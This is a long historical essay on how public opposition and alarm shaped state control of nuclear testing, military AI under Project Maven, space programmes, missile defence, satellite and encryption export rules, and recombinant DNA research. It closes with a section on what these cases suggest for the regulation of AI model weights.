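The campaign against nuclear fallout achieved much more than the campus sit-ins. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists later found radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures against testing, and in 1961 the newly formed Women Strike for Peace organized street protests by mothers. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave such campaigners much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards a test ban treaty. Fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis also helped move him towards it.

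The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first discussed a complete ban, but they couldn't agree on how many inspections it would take to catch underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. America's military chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued vigorously, and Kennedy promised Senate leaders in writing that it would. The second step of displacement is unusually easy to document here because the sponsor said openly that it still wanted the work.

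| Nuclear tests | To the end of 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |
| Total | 591 | 1,199 |

The three countries carried out about two-thirds of their tests after the treaty. The totals make the acceleration look greater than it was, because the later period is longer and no later year matched the 177 tests of 1962. Underground testing also began before the treaty, and more than a third of the American tests up to the end of 1963 took place below ground.

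Public concern about nuclear war fell quickly. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64 percent of Americans in a 1959 survey called it the country's most urgent problem, but only 16 percent did so in 1964. Better relations with Moscow explain part of the drop, and the Vietnam War soon gave activists another cause. It was also harder to organize parents against underground tests than against fallout that contaminated milk. Those who still objected had to go to the test sites. In 1971 a small group, which later became Greenpeace, sailed from Vancouver towards Amchitka, an Alaskan island where the United States planned an underground test. The government carried out the test but then abandoned the site.

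The Partial Test Ban Treaty was a large gain for opponents of nuclear testing, even though the weapons work continued. Strontium levels in milk fell within a few years, and people all over the world benefited without having to persuade the military to disarm. Some underground tests still leaked, and France and China, which had not signed, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. For campaigners who saw fallout as one part of a dangerous arms race, the treaty was also a setback, because it removed the harm that had brought most people to their side. Still, it is hard to argue that they should have rejected it, since a complete ban was not on offer and holding out for one would have meant more fallout in the meantime.

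### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the software as a subcontractor. Its involvement became public in March 2018, and more than 3,000 employees soon signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, which ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work.

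Palantir took over Google's part in Project Maven, according to press reports in 2019. The data company had worked with the armed forces and intelligence agencies for years. It was a poor target for the same kind of protest because its leaders openly championed military work and its staff had joined knowing that. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year deal to bring the company's Maven Smart System to thousands of users in five military commands.

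More than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). The Marine Corps widened its own access in October, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

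Google's withdrawal can't explain most of this growth. Today's Maven is a general platform for military data, far broader than the video analysis that Google worked on, and Palantir might well have sold it to the Pentagon even if Google had stayed. The change of contractor removed a workforce willing to object from inside, but it didn't hide the programme, which officials now promote at conferences.

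The Google employees who did not want to build military AI themselves got their way within months, though nobody had promised them that the Pentagon would give up on it. Google never made the wider pledge they asked for, and in February 2025 it dropped its narrower ban on AI for weapons. That July, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each accepted a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later had a dispute with the Pentagon over the company's own limits on military use.

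## Space: public alarm, the nuclear freeze and missile defence

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, many Americans wanted more military technology, unlike Google's employees and MIT's students, who wanted less. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city, and people feared that the United States had fallen behind. Such fear can lead a government to start a state programme even when nobody opposes the technology.

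### Sputnik and the founding of NASA

In an interview quoted by NASA, the congressional aide Eilene Galloway recalled that after Sputnik's launch "it was almost as if a bomb had fallen" on Capitol Hill. According to the Eisenhower Library, President Eisenhower had already approved a scientific satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a research effort that began in July 1957. But Sputnik gave his government a reason to hurry.

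On February 7, 1958, the government created ARPA, the Pentagon office that later funded AI research. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* describes ARPA's first task as managing rocket programmes. In April, as NASA's *65 Years Ago* recounts, Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency, and he signed the law creating NASA in July. The law left military space work to the Defense Department, but a military rocket programme that ARPA had funded under the engineer Wernher von Braun moved to NASA and became civilian.

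The same alarm helped create a military agency and a civilian one within a year. It also sped up a secret third project, a reconnaissance satellite that would return its film to Earth. The Air Force had been developing reconnaissance satellites since before Sputnik, but details were leaking. Drew Ex Machina's *The First Discoverer Missions* (2019) reports that newspapers were calling the project "Big Brother" and "Spy in the Sky". In December 1957 Eisenhower's advisers met CIA and Air Force officials and agreed to split off the film-return satellite. According to *CORONA*, a history from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, Eisenhower approved this crash programme on the day his government created ARPA.

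The Air Force told the public that the Corona satellites were a research series called Discoverer. The cover story required real work, and another NRO history lists a chapter on designing a life-support system for primates. A top-secret report of March 1959, held in the Eisenhower Foundation's collection, warned that technical experts might still guess the truth. The CIA's *CORONA* (2015) says the world learned of the programme only in February 1995.

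Press attention and public alarm helped drive the satellite project further into secrecy, but opposition to it did not. The Air Force had wanted secrecy before Sputnik, mainly because the Soviet Union had objected to American cameras overhead.

Reporters could watch NASA's launches, scientists could use its findings, and Congress could question its managers about failures. But the historian Walter McDougall argued in *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985) that civilian space work also suited the secret programme. Eisenhower's officials wanted a scientific satellite to establish that spacecraft could pass freely over other countries, so that spy satellites could follow. Sputnik set that precedent for them. McDougall also saw the space race as the point at which the American government began permanently directing technological change for national purposes, a description that fits NASA as much as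 the Pentagon.

NASA took part in a deception more directly in May 1960. After the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane, the agency told reporters that the plane had been doing weather research, and Moscow then produced the pilot. The lie was serious, but NASA hid comparatively little of its own work. Its openness mostly worked more subtly, by making it easy for people who watched its launches to assume that they were seeing the whole American space programme.

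### The nuclear freeze movement

A quarter of a century later, President Reagan, facing a mass movement against nuclear weapons, announced a huge missile defence programme. The movement began with a proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst. Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, explains that Forsberg wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg deliberately kept the proposal moderate because she thought no disarmament campaign could succeed without the middle class.

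President Reagan's military build-up and his remark in October 1981 that a nuclear war might stay limited to Europe brought the nuclear freeze campaign many supporters. A Newsweek poll in March 1982 found 60 percent in favour of a freeze. That August the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. By November voters had approved the proposal in nine of the ten states that held referendums, with about 11.6 million votes for and 7.9 million against.

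The White House treated the freeze movement as a threat to its defence budget. In the spring of 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, set up an interdepartmental group to counter the movement. The group wanted Reagan to show that he shared people's fear of nuclear war, and he soon proposed talks with Moscow on reducing long-range weapons. Administration officials also lobbied against the freeze resolution, and Reagan tried to portray the movement as pro-Soviet or infiltrated by Soviet agents.

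On March 16, 1983, the House opened debate on a new freeze resolution. A week later Reagan announced on television that American scientists would look for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press nicknamed "Star Wars".

### What officials said about the decision

*Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989) is the fullest account of the decision. Baucom was the official historian of the Pentagon organization that ran SDI and interviewed most of the main participants.

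Baucom begins with the MX, the missile the Draper Laboratory had worked on. The Pentagon wanted to base it where a Soviet first strike could not destroy it. Officials considered more than thirty ways to do this. One would have shuttled missiles among shelters in Utah and Nevada, but many residents objected and Reagan dropped it. In November 1982 he proposed packing the missiles so closely together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy those arriving behind them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disagreed about whether this would work, and the House withheld the money.

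Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy, concluded that the United States could no longer keep up with the Soviet Union by building offensive missiles. He told Baucom that the administration had to "find a way to outflank the freeze movement". In the autumn of 1982 he told Reagan he was working on an idea that might do this, correct the nuclear imbalance and give American negotiators something to bargain with. Reagan told him to continue.

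Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, reached a similar position for different reasons. America's Catholic bishops were drafting a letter that questioned the morality of nuclear deterrence, and Watkins, a devout Catholic, heard that sailors were leaving the Navy because of it. He also thought the search for a safe base for the MX missile was hopeless. In January 1983 Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, assured him over lunch that missile defence would be feasible within twenty years. Watkins persuaded the other Joint Chiefs, and on February 11 they recommended missile defence to Reagan, with their chairman asking whether it would not be better to protect the American people than to avenge them.

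Very few people examined the idea before Reagan announced it. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* reports that the secretaries of state and defence learned the full plan only in mid-March. A normal review by their departments would have slowed or stopped it, since both were committed to deterrence. McFarlane wanted to wait, but Reagan's political advisers wanted a big new idea for his next defence speech. McFarlane told Baucom that Reagan himself wanted something reassuring that might slow the freeze movement.

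### Did the freeze movement produce SDI?

In *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), Frances FitzGerald attributes SDI to domestic politics. In Santese's summary, she argues that the administration turned to SDI because Reagan's popularity was falling, Congress was blocking the MX and the House was about to vote on the freeze. In this account, SDI was mainly a rhetorical device that let Reagan adopt the freeze movement's goal without its policy. Kirkus Reviews quotes her description of SDI as "Reagan's greatest triumph as an actor-storyteller". Many scientists doubted that the shield could work, which supports her view.

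Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, attributes SDI to Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons, a wish Lettow dates to years before Reagan took office. Reagan's interest in missile defence was older than the freeze campaign. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018) dates it to 1967, when he visited Teller's laboratory as governor of California. His first plan for nuclear forces, in October 1981, included research on missile defence. Baucom saw a draft of the speech announcing SDI on which Reagan had written the most famous lines himself, including the phrase "impotent and obsolete".

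Weapons scientists and their allies had also been lobbying for missile defence, but their influence is easy to exaggerate. Westwick (2008) notes in *Remembering Reagan and SDI* that Teller was frustrated by his lack of personal access to Reagan until September 1982. That December, a group of Reagan's friends, including Teller, drafted a State of the Union passage announcing missile defence, but White House staff refused to let Reagan use it.

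Within three months the White House had changed its mind. By then the Joint Chiefs had endorsed missile defence, and the House was about to vote on the freeze. Both happened in the same few weeks, so nobody can say with confidence which mattered more. Reagan credited the chiefs in the speech, but he would have been unlikely to tell a national audience if he was trying to outflank a popular movement.

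McFarlane's private reasons are therefore important, and they come close to the smoking-gun evidence described earlier, because a senior official who helped design the policy named the protest movement as a reason for it. But he was speaking more than four years later, and the interviews conflict. McFarlane recalled coordinating with Watkins through a colleague, which Watkins denied. McFarlane and the president's science adviser also disagreed about which day the adviser first heard of the plan. Documents from 1982 show that the White House was trying to weaken the movement, but the ones Santese cites don't propose using missile defence to do so. The State Department's *Ronald Reagan Administration (1981–1989)* still listed its volume of national security documents for 1981–84 as "Being Cleared" in 2026, so more evidence may appear.

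Governments also pursued missile defence without pressure from the freeze. The US Army had worked on it since the 1940s, and the Soviet Union maintained a system around Moscow though it faced no comparable protest movement. Aaron Bateman, defending his 2024 history of SDI in Arms Control Today, describes the programme as part of a broader change in the military use of space that began in the 1970s.

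The freeze movement probably helped determine when Reagan announced the programme and how he described it. The evidence that it determined whether he had a programme at all is weaker. Its strongest influence may have been indirect, because opposition to new missiles made a defensive system more attractive to officials who would otherwise have preferred to build them. But that opposition extended well beyond the freeze movement, to ranchers, conservative members of Congress and, in the case of one plan, some of the Joint Chiefs.

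The armed forces already ran missile defence research, and the Pentagon brought much of it together under a new organization in 1984, so SDI was not a takeover of civilian technology. But the speech made it hard for campaigners to mobilize people, because they now had to oppose a research project that promised to protect the public. George Shultz, then secretary of state, recalled in a memoir reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation that many Americans found a shield more appealing than a "mere nuclear freeze".

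The movement did not collapse at once. In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by a wide margin. Santese reports that Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and then polled people about SDI instead. Reagan won forty-nine states that November against a candidate who supported the freeze. By the end of the century the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI without producing an operable system, according to the Center for History and New Media.

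### Commercial satellites as weapons

In 1999 the American government brought communications satellites under the rules for exporting weapons, although no movement had demanded it and the satellite makers opposed it. The change followed a scandal over China. American companies had been launching satellites on cheap Chinese rockets, and in February 1996 a rocket carrying a satellite built by Loral crashed into a village. Loral's engineers helped investigate the failure, and members of Congress feared that their advice would also improve China's nuclear missiles, which use similar technology.

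In 1998 Congress ordered that satellites return to the munitions list, the State Department's catalogue of military goods. CSIS, a Washington research institute, says the government had generally regulated them as defence articles since 1976, apart from a short period under the Commerce Department in 1996–98. The listing was a limited form of security control, since private companies still owned the satellites and chose what to build, but they now had to sell television relays under rules written for weapons. Under the earlier framings, Congress was protecting an asset from a rival.

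The rules also affected foreign manufacturers. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs explains that a single American component could bring a foreign satellite under US export controls, so foreign companies had a reason to avoid American parts altogether. In 2003 the Arab satellite operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier. The Space Review attributes the decision mainly to fear of the export rules.

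Estimates of the total damage vary widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, quoted in Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012), put the loss at $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009. The Space Review's estimate of $1.5 billion to $3 billion included only orders from Chinese customers that went to other suppliers. The association's figure covers much more business, but the association was lobbying for looser rules.

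Estimates of market share are also hard to compare. Breaking Defense cites a CSIS finding that the American share of space commerce fell from about 70 percent to less than 30 percent by 2008. New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap* reports a fall from 83 to 50 percent for commercial satellites. American companies would probably have lost some of this business anyway, because European manufacturers were improving and the telecommunications boom ended soon after the rules changed. The Arabsat order is good evidence that American companies lost sales because of the rules, but no one has shown that the rules caused most of the decline.

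Reversing the policy took about fifteen years, largely because Congress had put satellites on the munitions list by law, so the president could not remove them. After years of complaints from manufacturers, Congress asked the Pentagon to assess the risks of looser controls, which published its report in 2012. According to Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*, Congress restored the president's authority late that year. The government proposed new rules in May 2013 and published them in May 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce. The rules moved many commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department and took full effect that November. More sensitive satellites stayed on the munitions list, and Congress kept its ban on satellite exports to China.

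## Cryptography: public opposition that undid state control

For decades, the United States kept American encryption products on the same munitions list as satellites. Unlike most opponents in the earlier cases, those in the encryption dispute wanted the technology to spread and objected to state control of it.

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and keeps a second key, the only one that can unscramble it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted to restrict the technology because foreign governments might adopt codes the agency couldn't break or learn how to attack American codes.

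### A letter, two secrecy orders and a failed bill

Two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. According to the NSA's declassified internal history, the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public", but it had little legal power to do so. In April 1977, two NSA officials suggested to the National Science Foundation, which funded cryptography research, that a presidential directive gave their agency control of the field. The House Committee on Government Operations reports that the foundation's staff had already checked and knew of no such directive for research. The NSA officials remarked that they "would have to get a law passed".

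That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He gave only his home address and warned that the papers might break the arms export rules. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the symposium went ahead, although some graduate students had their advisers present their papers so that their universities would back them legally. The government took no action. A Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. The NSA's history agrees but adds that he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under discussion.

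In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received an official secrecy order. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed his encryption device. A second order that year covered a voice scrambler that cost about $100, invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners. Time reported that the inventors had already turned down research contracts and consulting work from the NSA.

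The NSA's experts disagreed about whether to impose a secrecy order on the scrambler. A declassified document, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), shows that the research and code-protection directorates thought the device relied on well-known techniques and opposed the order. The operations directorate wanted it. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's new director, chose to "err on the side of national security". After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year. The House committee later called the Davida order unjustified and found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were "born classified", as restricted data on nuclear weapons was.

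Inman also sought new powers. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years. Violators could face prison. Congress never seriously considered the bill, which came while President Carter was giving the Commerce Department responsibility for civilian cryptography.

In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director and argued that uncontrolled publication endangered the country. This fear was reasonable because, as Wallerstein explains, code machines stay in service for decades, so a new theoretical paper might expose equipment designed soon after the Second World War. But he also notes that businesses needed encryption to protect against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could harm national security.

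Inman settled for voluntary review. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel rejected a compulsory system and proposed that authors send manuscripts to the agency when they submitted them to journals. Authors could ignore the NSA's advice. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems in two, which the parties resolved. Davida dissented, fearing that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA worried instead that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

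### Export rules and the Clipper chip

The government had more success controlling products than papers, as Diffie and the computer scientist Susan Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). Exporting encryption as a munition required a licence for each sale, naming the customer. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and found it expensive to produce two versions of everything, so many sold the weaker export version at home too. Officials could therefore limit encryption inside the United States without asking Congress to restrict its use.

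In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered companies an alternative, a government-designed chip called Clipper that encrypted telephone calls. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the chip as voluntary and said it would protect privacy while letting police carry out lawful wiretaps.

Clipper used key escrow, meaning that the government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key to scramble it. Each chip also sent a block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, which was encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could record the call, read the serial number, obtain both halves of the chip's key and use it to decrypt the temporary key. To stop users from leaving out the block, the receiving chip did not work until it received a valid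 block.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way round this in 1994. As he recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the chip checked the block using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try made-up blocks until the chip accepted one. The call would be securely encrypted, and the police would recover nothing.

Critics also distrusted Clipper because the administration kept its algorithm secret and declined to rule out legal limits on other encryption. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin cite a classified 1992 FBI report that argued for banning encryption the police could not read. Critics therefore had good reason to fear that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

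In January 1994 leading cryptographers asked President Clinton to withdraw Clipper. CPSR's *Electronic Petition to Oppose Clipper* invited the public to add their names by email, and more than 47,000 people did. The group's press release, *Computer Users Call on Administration to Drop Encoding Plan*, said that 80 percent of the American public opposed Clipper. This figure came from a poll published in Time (1994). The pollsters told 1,000 people about the chip before recording their opposition, so the result doesn't show that most Americans already had a view. But two-thirds of respondents said that protecting the privacy of calls mattered more than preserving police wiretaps.

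The government still approved Clipper as a federal standard about two weeks after the cryptographers' letter opposing it. But the system was voluntary and needed buyers, and AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip. AT&T did so after the government persuaded it to replace the ordinary encryption in its secure telephone and agreed to buy a significant number of the new phones. In securitization theory's terms, equipment makers and their customers were the audience, and few of them accepted the proposal.

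*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because it required expensive hardware when software could do the same work almost free, and because a database of everyone's keys would attract thieves. His account is more convincing, since the administration pursued other forms of key escrow for several years after he exposed the flaw.

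### The retreat, 1996–2000

At Congress's request, the National Research Council assembled sixteen experts to study encryption policy. Thirteen received security clearances, and many had worked in government, so officials could not easily dismiss them as outsiders who lacked access to classified information. Their report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages and recommended looser export controls.

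The administration did not accept the advice at once. In November 1996 Clinton took most commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department, but many of the same officials moved with it. The administration then loosened the limits on key length in stages. Each additional bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to break as a 40-bit one.

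| Date | Encryption that companies could export fairly easily |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Approved algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits |
| 1997–98 | 56-bit products, if the maker promised to develop a way to recover keys |
| September 1998 | Products with keys of up to 56 bits |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a one-time review |

Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein, who had been a graduate student at Berkeley, was challenging the rules in court. He had written a short program that turned a legally exportable function into an encryption system, and he claimed a right to publish it online. In 1996 a judge ruled that source code, the form in which programmers write software, is speech. She found the arms export rules unconstitutional, and later the Commerce Department rules that replaced them. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel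 could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing.

Another challenger, Phil Karn, lost in the trial court in 1996. He wanted to export a disk containing source code that readers abroad could already buy in a printed book.

By 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had passed five committees and was on its way to the full House. That September the administration announced new rules that would have much the same effect. Diffie and Landau argue that changing the rules itself let the administration keep control of the details, which a law would have taken away. The European Union ended most of its internal controls in June 2000, and the United States loosened its controls again the next month.

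This was partial desecuritization. The journalist Steven Levy, quoted by Kehl and colleagues, wrote, "It was official: public crypto was our friend." Ordinary companies could now sell strong encryption abroad, but the government still reviewed products and kept tighter limits on sales to foreign governments and on equipment for large communications networks, which were the intelligence agencies' main targets.

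### Which causes were necessary

Attempts to control research had failed by the early 1980s, but export controls on products lasted almost twenty years longer. Critics made similar arguments about free speech and privacy in both periods. Those arguments could protect research because the NSA needed either a new law or the researchers' cooperation to restrict it. But the arguments can't explain why the export controls ended when they did.

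Commercial demand best explains the timing and was probably necessary. Diffie and Landau put the internet first among the causes, because online business could not work safely without encryption. Jarvis and Martin argue that the decisive factor in key escrow's failure was industry's warning that it would limit American companies' growth abroad. They obtained just over a fifth of the 55 interviews they requested, and the interviewees may have had reputations to defend. But the politics fit their explanation, since Congress was moving towards the industry's position and Vice President Al Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. The armed forces also wanted cheap commercial products with good security, which export controls discouraged companies from making.

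The industry's complaint was strong because foreign suppliers also offered encryption. The NSA's history cites a 1994 study that counted some 1,952 encryption products in thirty-three countries. When customers could buy encryption elsewhere, the rules cost American companies sales without denying foreigners much. But foreign competition alone had not quickly led to looser controls on satellite exports. The president could loosen the encryption rules without new legislation, unlike the satellite rule, and Congress was pushing him to do so.

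Free copying undermined the security case for control. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program that soon spread abroad. Customs officials investigated, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. MIT Press had by then printed the source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it. So the criminals whom officials described could already get strong encryption. Yet even in 2000, Diffie and Landau considered the share of the world's communications that encryption protected "minuscule". PGP helped determined users, but a change in the rules mattered more for everyone else. Free copying was probably also necessary to undo the controls, because without free software officials could have argued much more plausibly that controls kept encryption from criminals.

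The courts were probably not necessary to undo state control. Bernstein's victories may have encouraged the government to settle before the Supreme Court could rule against it, but they left no final judgment. Karn's defeat shows that the outcome was uncertain.

The effect of activists is harder to separate from the other causes. Levy's *Crypto Rebels* (1993) portrayed a "swelling movement" of privacy campaigners and hackers, and he later subtitled his book about the dispute *How the Code Rebels Beat the Government*. Zimmermann was one of those rebels, and a campaign group sponsored Bernstein's lawsuit. The activists' software probably mattered more than their petitions, which produced no immediate change in policy. But organized opposition also gave companies allies across the political spectrum, so industry does not deserve all the credit.

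Officials also weakened their own position through the threats they emphasized. Diffie and Landau explain that most American interception targeted foreign countries, many of them friendly, which was awkward to admit, so officials talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles instead. The officials' proposals then moved towards what police needed, such as access with a court order, and intelligence agencies that wanted to collect messages in bulk became less enthusiastic.

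### Secret weakening and the dispute since 2013

The state may have lost the public argument and then pursued the same end in secret. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strongly supported this objection. The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products.

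The best-known example was Dual EC, a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys. The NSA had promoted it, and the government's civilian standards institute published it as a standard in 2006. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output and work out the keys. After the leaks, the institute told people to stop using Dual EC and then withdrew it.

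However, intelligence agencies were secretly weakening encryption before the open controls were defeated in the 1990s, so that defeat may have increased covert work but did not start it. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged code machines to governments. Later that decade, the NSA urged IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, the government's standard for unclassified data, from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, and the NSA helped strengthen the algorithm against other attacks.

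Secret weakening was also worse for oversight. Engineers could test Clipper and companies could refuse to buy it, but users of Dual EC did not know they had a reason to refuse it. Still, the weakening compromised particular products but did not give the NSA control of the whole field. Researchers outside the government were able to study the published standard and identify the danger before Snowden's leaks.

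Companies responded to the leaks by encrypting more. In September 2014 Apple announced that iPhones would encrypt their data by default, and Google made a similar promise for Android. FBI officials complained that this would put people beyond the law. In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, as Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* recounts. The FBI dropped the case after someone else found a way in. A 2020 bill could have compelled companies to break their own encryption, according to R Street Institute's *What are the Crypto Wars?* (2021), but it did not pass.

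Police warnings about encryption had some substance, but early evidence suggested that officers could adapt. Blaze found that encryption came up in only six of 3,194 American wiretap cases in 2010 and never kept investigators from the evidence. A readable copy of the messages usually existed on a computer that police could reach. Those figures predate default encryption on phones, so they can't settle the later dispute.

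The case for built-in access weakened in 2024, when Chinese hackers entered American telephone networks and reportedly reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Federal officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

European governments have continued to press for access to encrypted data. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from British users the next month. American officials said in August that Britain had backed down, but in October the press reported a new order limited to British users' data. EU governments agreed in November to drop mandatory message scanning from their position on a child protection law, and negotiations with the European Parliament continued into 2026. These disputes mostly concern access to data, and none of these governments was trying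 to bring back general control over who may study or publish encryption.

### What carries over to AI

AI models with downloadable weights can also be copied freely. Once thousands of people have the files, a government can punish distribution but can't recall every copy. It can still try to stop the next release. Zimmermann could write PGP by himself, but a company needs a large data center to train a leading model, and officials know where those buildings are. If the company also keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through its servers, the state has one organization to regulate and a limited number of sites to guard.

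Commercial demand is strong for both kinds of model, but it may protect them less from state control than it protected encryption. Security controls weakened encryption products, which made them worse for customers. But a government could put a frontier lab's training work under military secrecy and still let the lab sell access to the finished model. Such control would be more limited if another country offered equally good models, especially as downloadable weights, which can cross borders without any continuing service from the developer.

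The legal argument is also weaker for model weights. The judges in *Bernstein* protected source code because programmers read and write it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read weights that way. A developer could still claim that publishing them is part of scientific communication, but a company that keeps its weights private can't.

Opponents of AI are also unlikely to unite with the industry as opponents of Clipper did, because many of them want the government to restrict AI companies. In a keynote published by Signal, the encrypted messaging service, the speaker warned that privacy campaigners cannot repeat their 1990s strategy, because companies now collect ever more personal data to train AI. Strong encryption can stop an eavesdropper from reading a message on its way to a company, but it can't stop the company from reading the message if the company holds the key.

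## Biology: public opposition, disarmament and biodefence

Molecular biologists asked for limits on their own research in the 1970s, while cryptographers were resisting official limits on theirs. American biology has had several disputes over such limits since the 1960s. Different disputes led to civilian safety rules, the closure of a weapons programme, police checks on scientists and a ban on government funding.

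### Recombinant DNA, 1973–77

In 1973 biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. Russo recounts in *Reconsidering Asilomar* that a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford soon called for an international moratorium. In their 1974 letter, they also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the civilian agency that funds much of American medical research, to consider writing guidelines.

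The letter led to a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write that the conference was held to review the science and discuss how to deal with possible biological hazards. The organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with tighter containment for riskier experiments, but that a few experiments should not go ahead yet. An NIH committee met the day after the conference ended and began turning these conclusions into guidelines, which the agency issued on June 23, 1976.

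That evening the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a special laboratory to do such work. Residents filled City Hall, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the experiments that NIH considered more dangerous, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

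The council also asked for a citizens' review board. Some people wanted it to include supporters and opponents of the research along with neutral residents, but the Cambridge City Manager (1976) thought this would set the members against one another, so he chose only people with no stake in the research. According to Cambridge Day, they included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had experience of biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they unanimously recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with some local additions.

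Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the Cambridge City Council adopted the board's proposals in February 1977 and voted down an amendment by the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, that would have banned the research. Vellucci then voted for the ordinance, which made the decision unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. One of its rules required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. The ordinance covered everyone in the city, whereas the NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took the agency's money.

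Opposition clearly produced these rules. The scientists had asked a named agency for guidelines and received them within two years, and the city wrote its ordinance on the advice of a board it had created because of the protests. One objection is that the scientists at Asilomar were regulating themselves and, by treating the problem as one of containment, ensured the work would continue. The Cambridge board's conclusion partly answers this objection, since its members gained nothing from the research and still reached a similar view.

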